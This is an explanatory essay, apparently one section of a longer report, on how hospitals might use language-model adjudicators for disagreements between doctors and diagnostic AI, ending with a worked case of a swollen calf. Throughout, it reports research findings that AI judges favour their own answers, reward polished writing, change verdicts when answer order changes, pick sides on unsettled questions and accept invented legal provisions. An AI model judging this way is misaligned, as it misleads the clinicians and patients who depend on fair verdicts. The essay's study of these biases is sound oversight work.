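The Dutch screening records are the best evidence for recording answers independently. Blinded readers disagreed more than twice as often as unblinded ones, and screening found more cancers when every dispute led to a recall.

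*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge an AI's answer after reading it. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Researching online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Specialists would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

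These participants gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, so answering first doesn't prevent influence, but it does make the influence measurable. If an adjudicator first reaches the same diagnosis as the expert and then switches to the AI's, either a good argument or persuasive prose changed the verdict, and a person should find out which.

A model that answers the disputed question before judging should not treat its own answer as an answer key. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that marked other answers against their own. The judges marked better where their own answer was right and worse where it was wrong. The paper recommends the method mainly for judges that are accurate in the subject.

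### One format

Small changes in wording can reduce self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, explain their choices, and then judge their own answers against other models'. When a separate model replaced two words in a judge's own wrong answer with synonyms, the judge chose the other model's correct answer more often. Similar edits had much less effect when both answers came from other models, so the edits probably worked by disguising the author rather than by making the answer worse.

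A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer into its own style, made the judge more likely to choose its own answer when that answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Putting answers in a common format can therefore reduce an adjudicator's preference for a style, but it does not correct an error that the adjudicator shares with the AI.

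Cutting both answers to a bare diagnosis would remove even more style, but could also remove too much information. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave one-word answers very low scores, apparently because they contained so little to assess. A reasonable compromise is for each answer to give the diagnosis, the findings in the notes that support it and any that count against it, within a fixed word limit. Someone should check a sample of the rewritten answers for changes in meaning.

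### Reliability without labels

Hiding the source labels stops the adjudicator from deferring to the word "expert", but it also hides useful information. If dermatologists win most disputes with a particular AI about rashes, the adjudicator should take that into account.

The hospital can instead use each side's measured accuracy on that type of case. The adjudicator gives odds on the unlabelled answers, and a simple program multiplies the odds in the expert's favour by the ratio of the expert's correct answers to the AI's in past disputes of that type.

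Some recent models can weigh a track record well themselves, but a program applies the same weight every time. Using a program also lets the adjudicator read the case without seeing the labels.

The drawback is that each type of case needs its own record, and a small record leaves the multiplier uncertain. If the expert was right in 35 of 50 past disputes, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and the right multiplier anywhere from 1.3 to 4.9. The record must also come from later diagnoses or other outcomes. If it came from the adjudicator's own past verdicts, any bias in those verdicts would make new ones more biased.

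### Choosing the model and swapping the order

Using an unrelated model as the judge makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.24 for different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. Accuracy and a good audit result should therefore take priority over whether the judge is unrelated.

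Swapping the order of two answers changes some models' choices more often than others'. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers of roughly equal quality in both orders. Their published rates imply that, when other models had written both answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same answer in both orders for about 84% of pairs, compared with about 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some switching is harmless when two answers are equally good, but Llama also identified clearly better answers only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

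If the verdict changes with the order, the hospital should record it as "cannot tell".

### Evidence and abstention

A judge that is unsure can look for evidence before it gives up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on general-knowledge questions:

1. The judge marks an answer right or wrong from memory. If its uncertainty is below a set threshold, the verdict stands.
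2. Otherwise, software searches the web and the judge marks the answer again with the top three results.
3. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains.

The researchers set the thresholds using cases with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts would stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, one small judge could settle 7% of cases in a difficult set of questions without web searches and 82% with them. With a limit of 5%, it settled almost none, even with searches. Search results made a judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

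A low limit also requires many test cases, because a few correct verdicts could be luck. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a hospital would need at least 59 accepted verdicts without a single mistake, since

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

This calculation assumes that the hospital fixed the threshold in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that allows for the search.

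The limit applies to all verdicts together, so it does not control the error gap. Every mistake could still favour the AI.

A patient's diagnosis is not on the web, so a medical adjudicator would have to cite the patient's notes, test results and guidelines. A program can check that a quotation appears in the notes, but a person may need to decide whether it supports the verdict. These checks are necessary because GPT-4o gave high marks to legal judgments that contained invented provisions.

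Suggestions about what to check may not help if they come from the AI whose answer is disputed. Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study received research questions written by GPT-4, and they did no better than the others (73% correct against 74%). Specialists thought only 39% of GPT-4's questions on the problems it had got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

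The available evidence can't settle some disputes, but model judges tend to pick a winner anyway. Radharapu and colleagues collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or the answer is unknown, such as whether parallel universes exist. They had five models answer the questions directly, with a neutral option, and judge pairs of opposing answers, with ties allowed. On questions that science has not settled, GPT-4o was neutral 78 percentage points less often when judging than when answering directly.

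The judging prompt may explain some of this, because its criteria included qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and one answer to an open question can be better written than another. But rewarding better writing is a danger in medicine, because when the notes don't show which of two diagnoses is right, the judge may choose the one with the better-written explanation.

The prompt should offer "cannot tell" as an option, since Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often took a side when it had no neutral option. It should also offer "neither", because both parties can be wrong. These options will not be enough by themselves, because *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain on unanswerable questions, although models that did abstain were usually right to do so. Verdicts that change with the order of the two positions, or that lack evidence, should count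 as uncertain even if the model sounds sure.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The adjudicator's best guess about who is right may not be the best basis for action. If p is the probability of disease, the average cost of recalling a patient unnecessarily is (1 − p) × C(false recall), and the average cost of dismissing a patient who has the disease is p × C(miss). Recall is therefore the better choice when

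p > C(false recall) / [C(false recall) + C(miss)].

If a miss is 50 times worse than a false recall, the hospital should recall a patient whenever her probability of disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore recall her even if the adjudicator is 95% sure that she is healthy.

How much worse a miss is than a false recall is a value judgement, and it can change the decision. In the London study, arbiters overruled the AI on about 2,400 women, and the AI had correctly marked a later cancer in at least 48 of them, or 2%. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false recall, dismissing these women as a group was close to the right decision, even if a recall would have found every one of those cancers. If it is 100 times worse, the threshold for recall falls to about 1%, and recalling them might have been better, depending on how many of the cancers further tests would have found at the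 time.

A clinic can also use the relative harm of misses and false recalls to choose which cases a person should review. Suppose a review is a fifth as bad as a false recall, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false recall, and the reviewer is always right. A review is then worthwhile when p is between 0.4% and 80%. Below that range the model can dismiss the patient, and above it the model can recall her. Reviewers make mistakes too, so the real range would be narrower.

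This only works if the probabilities are accurate. Of the patients the model gives a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 should have the disease. Checking this takes many cases, since even 1,000 such patients would include only about 20 with the disease.

The final audit also needs a large sample. In Norway, about 0.55% of the women whom both readers had cleared later developed cancer, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain five or six such women. Finding them through cancer registries and the next routine screen is cheaper than running extra tests.

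### Panels and consensus

Adding judges has worked poorly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Kohli's best single judge outscored the panel of nine, 84.2% to 77.7% on one dataset and 91.2% to 88.7% on another. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

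*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares panels with their most accurate member on seven sets of scores and finds no panel clearly better on any set. The paper also examines 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confident but disagreed with the official label. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's in 82 of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but a unanimous panel is not proof of a correct verdict.

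If a hospital doesn't know which judge is best, a panel can still protect it from relying on a poor one. If it has enough cases with known outcomes to identify the best judge, it should probably use that judge alone and spend the savings on human review.

Another approach adjusts judges' ratings towards their consensus. In *UDA* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had ten models judge one another's answers and turned each judge's choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. They then trained a small neural network to adjust the ratings so that the judges agreed more. On 100 new questions, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

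But the plain average of the judges' unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89. A hospital that already has verdicts from all ten judges would do better to average them without adjustment. The adjustment might help when a hospital can afford only one judge per new case.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the method that did not compare the two answers with the judge's own. The judges then agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than before any adjustment. Judges can therefore agree more while becoming less accurate. The researchers warn that consensus may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Because models wrote all the answers, the study would not reveal a shared preference for machine-written text over an expert's. The method also rates models over many questions and has not been tested for settling a single dispute.

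### Separate criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by asking the judge to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. Across four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%, and the models could still recognise clearly better answers. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

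Much of the average improvement came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. GPT-5 and Gemini decided which answers were of equal quality, and no person wrote any of the answers. The method is therefore promising for comparisons between models, but untested for disputes between a model and an expert.

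The choice of criteria is also a problem for medical disputes. A wrong diagnosis could win on relevance, depth and clarity despite losing on accuracy and logic. A hospital should use only criteria that help establish whether the diagnosis is correct, such as whether it fits the test results and the timing of the symptoms. Even then, GPT-5's self-preference on programming checklists suggests that some bias would remain.

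### Debate

In a debate, each side argues for its answer and criticises the other's before a judge decides. The judge might learn something from this that neither side would have volunteered.

Radharapu and colleagues tested three-round debates on their questions without consensus. How often a debate ended in a tie depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, whichever models were arguing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11%. This suggests that the judges' decisions depended more on their own tendencies than on the arguments, although the tie rates do not show which side won the other debates.

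Debate has not clearly helped human judges either. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of difficult questions correctly. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73%. The debate had only one round of arguments, so longer debates might do better.

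Recchia and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found debate worked better than hearing from one AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time, which is a weak baseline. They knew of no public test with human judges in which debate, or any similar method, had beaten a leading model that argued for the answer it thought was right.

A debate between a doctor and an AI would take up the doctor's time, and the doctor's replies might reveal which of them was the doctor. The AI could also produce long, polished replies almost instantly, which would bring back the advantages a common format is meant to remove.

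### Alternatives to a model adjudicator

A human arbiter can examine the patient, order a test and take responsibility for the decision. Human arbiters are also probably less likely than another language model to make the same mistakes as the AI. But they are slow and expensive, and the Swedish panels seem to have given the AI's opinion too little weight.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the people were not. This is a reason to choose arbiters who are better than the AI at the type of case in dispute.

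If the expert and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, taking a majority vote with one more model is the same as letting that model adjudicate. Adding three models that share the AI's mistake would leave the expert outvoted four to one. Averaging can still be a good choice for routine decisions between models. In the systematic reviews, it saved more work than an adjudicator did and cost far less.

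The hospital could also use disagreement only to choose cases for experts, without letting any model settle disputes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of tutoring that took this approach. Six models used an early set of guidelines to sort 6,595 remarks by tutors into 30 categories. Two experts, who did not see the models' labels, then labelled 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, and wrote explanations for their choices. This took each expert about 2.8 hours. A model used the experts' explanations to rewrite the guidelines.

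The researchers tested each set of guidelines on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled:

| Guidelines | Models' labels that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model without experts | 53.1% |
| Developed by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from the experts' 120 labels and explanations | 64.9% |

The experts' explanations helped, since a model that saw the disagreements without the explanations produced no improvement. But the experts had already worked on the project for six months, so a new expert might achieve less in the same 2.8 hours.

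Sending disagreements to experts avoids giving a biased adjudicator the final word. But it leaves errors shared by the expert and the AI unchecked, as does the screening rule that counts the AI only when it agrees with the first reader. It also requires enough experts to settle the disputes. Where experts are scarce, the model could settle clear, low-stakes disputes and leave the rest to them.

### Verdicts as training labels

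A biased verdict normally affects one case. If developers then use it to train the diagnostic AI, it can affect many more.

In the audit of 400 disputes, the adjudicator wrongly sided with the AI 63 times and with the expert 22 times. Training the AI on these verdicts would reinforce 63 of its mistakes and teach it 22 new ones. It would also correct 117 mistakes, so the AI might well improve overall. The danger is that the adjudicator fails to detect the 63 mistakes that training would reinforce.

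After training on the adjudicator's verdicts, the AI would probably agree with the adjudicator more often. If the hospital measured progress by how many disputes the AI won, the AI's score could rise even on types of case where it had not become more accurate. The adjudicator would also be less independent of the AI. Li, Sun and colleagues found this problem, which they call preference leakage, between judges and models trained on data from those judges.

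Yang and colleagues recommend testing judges for bias before developers use their preferences for training. This is worthwhile, but a test for self-preference would not catch an error that the judge shares with the AI. For disputed cases, later diagnoses or blinded experts' verdicts are safer labels than the judge's preferences. The hospital should keep its audit cases out of the training data. Otherwise, it won't be able to tell whether the AI has improved or has just learned those cases.

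### A dispute over a swollen leg

Suppose a man has had a painful, swollen calf since a long run three days ago. His doctor records a strained muscle. An AI system separately reads the same notes and suggests deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs.

Software puts both answers in the same short format and removes the labels. The adjudicator, a model from another developer, first reads only the notes. It rates a strain as most likely and puts the probability of a clot at 12%. After it reads the two answers, its estimate for a clot is 20% when the clot is listed first and 14% when the strain is listed first. It chooses the strain both times.

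The adjudicator quotes a measurement from the notes showing that one calf is 3 cm larger than the other, and a program confirms the quotation is accurate. The hospital leaves the odds unchanged because it has outcomes for only 12 earlier disputes about swollen legs, too few to show whether its doctors or the AI are usually right.

The hospital considers a missed clot 50 times worse than an unnecessary ultrasound scan, so it should scan anyone whose risk is above about 2%. All three estimates are well above that. Even if the adjudicator overstates the risk fivefold, correcting the lowest estimate would still leave it at 2.4%. The case therefore goes to a second doctor, who orders the scan. If the hospital had asked only who was probably right, it would have sided with the first doctor and sent the man home.

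The scan shows no clot. The man has a burst Baker's cyst, a pocket of fluid behind the knee that can cause the same symptoms. The hospital records the dispute as "neither" and counts a mistake against both the doctor and the AI. If the AI had also diagnosed a strain, there would have been no dispute and probably no scan. The hospital might then have learned of the mistake only if its random sample of agreed diagnoses had included the man's case.
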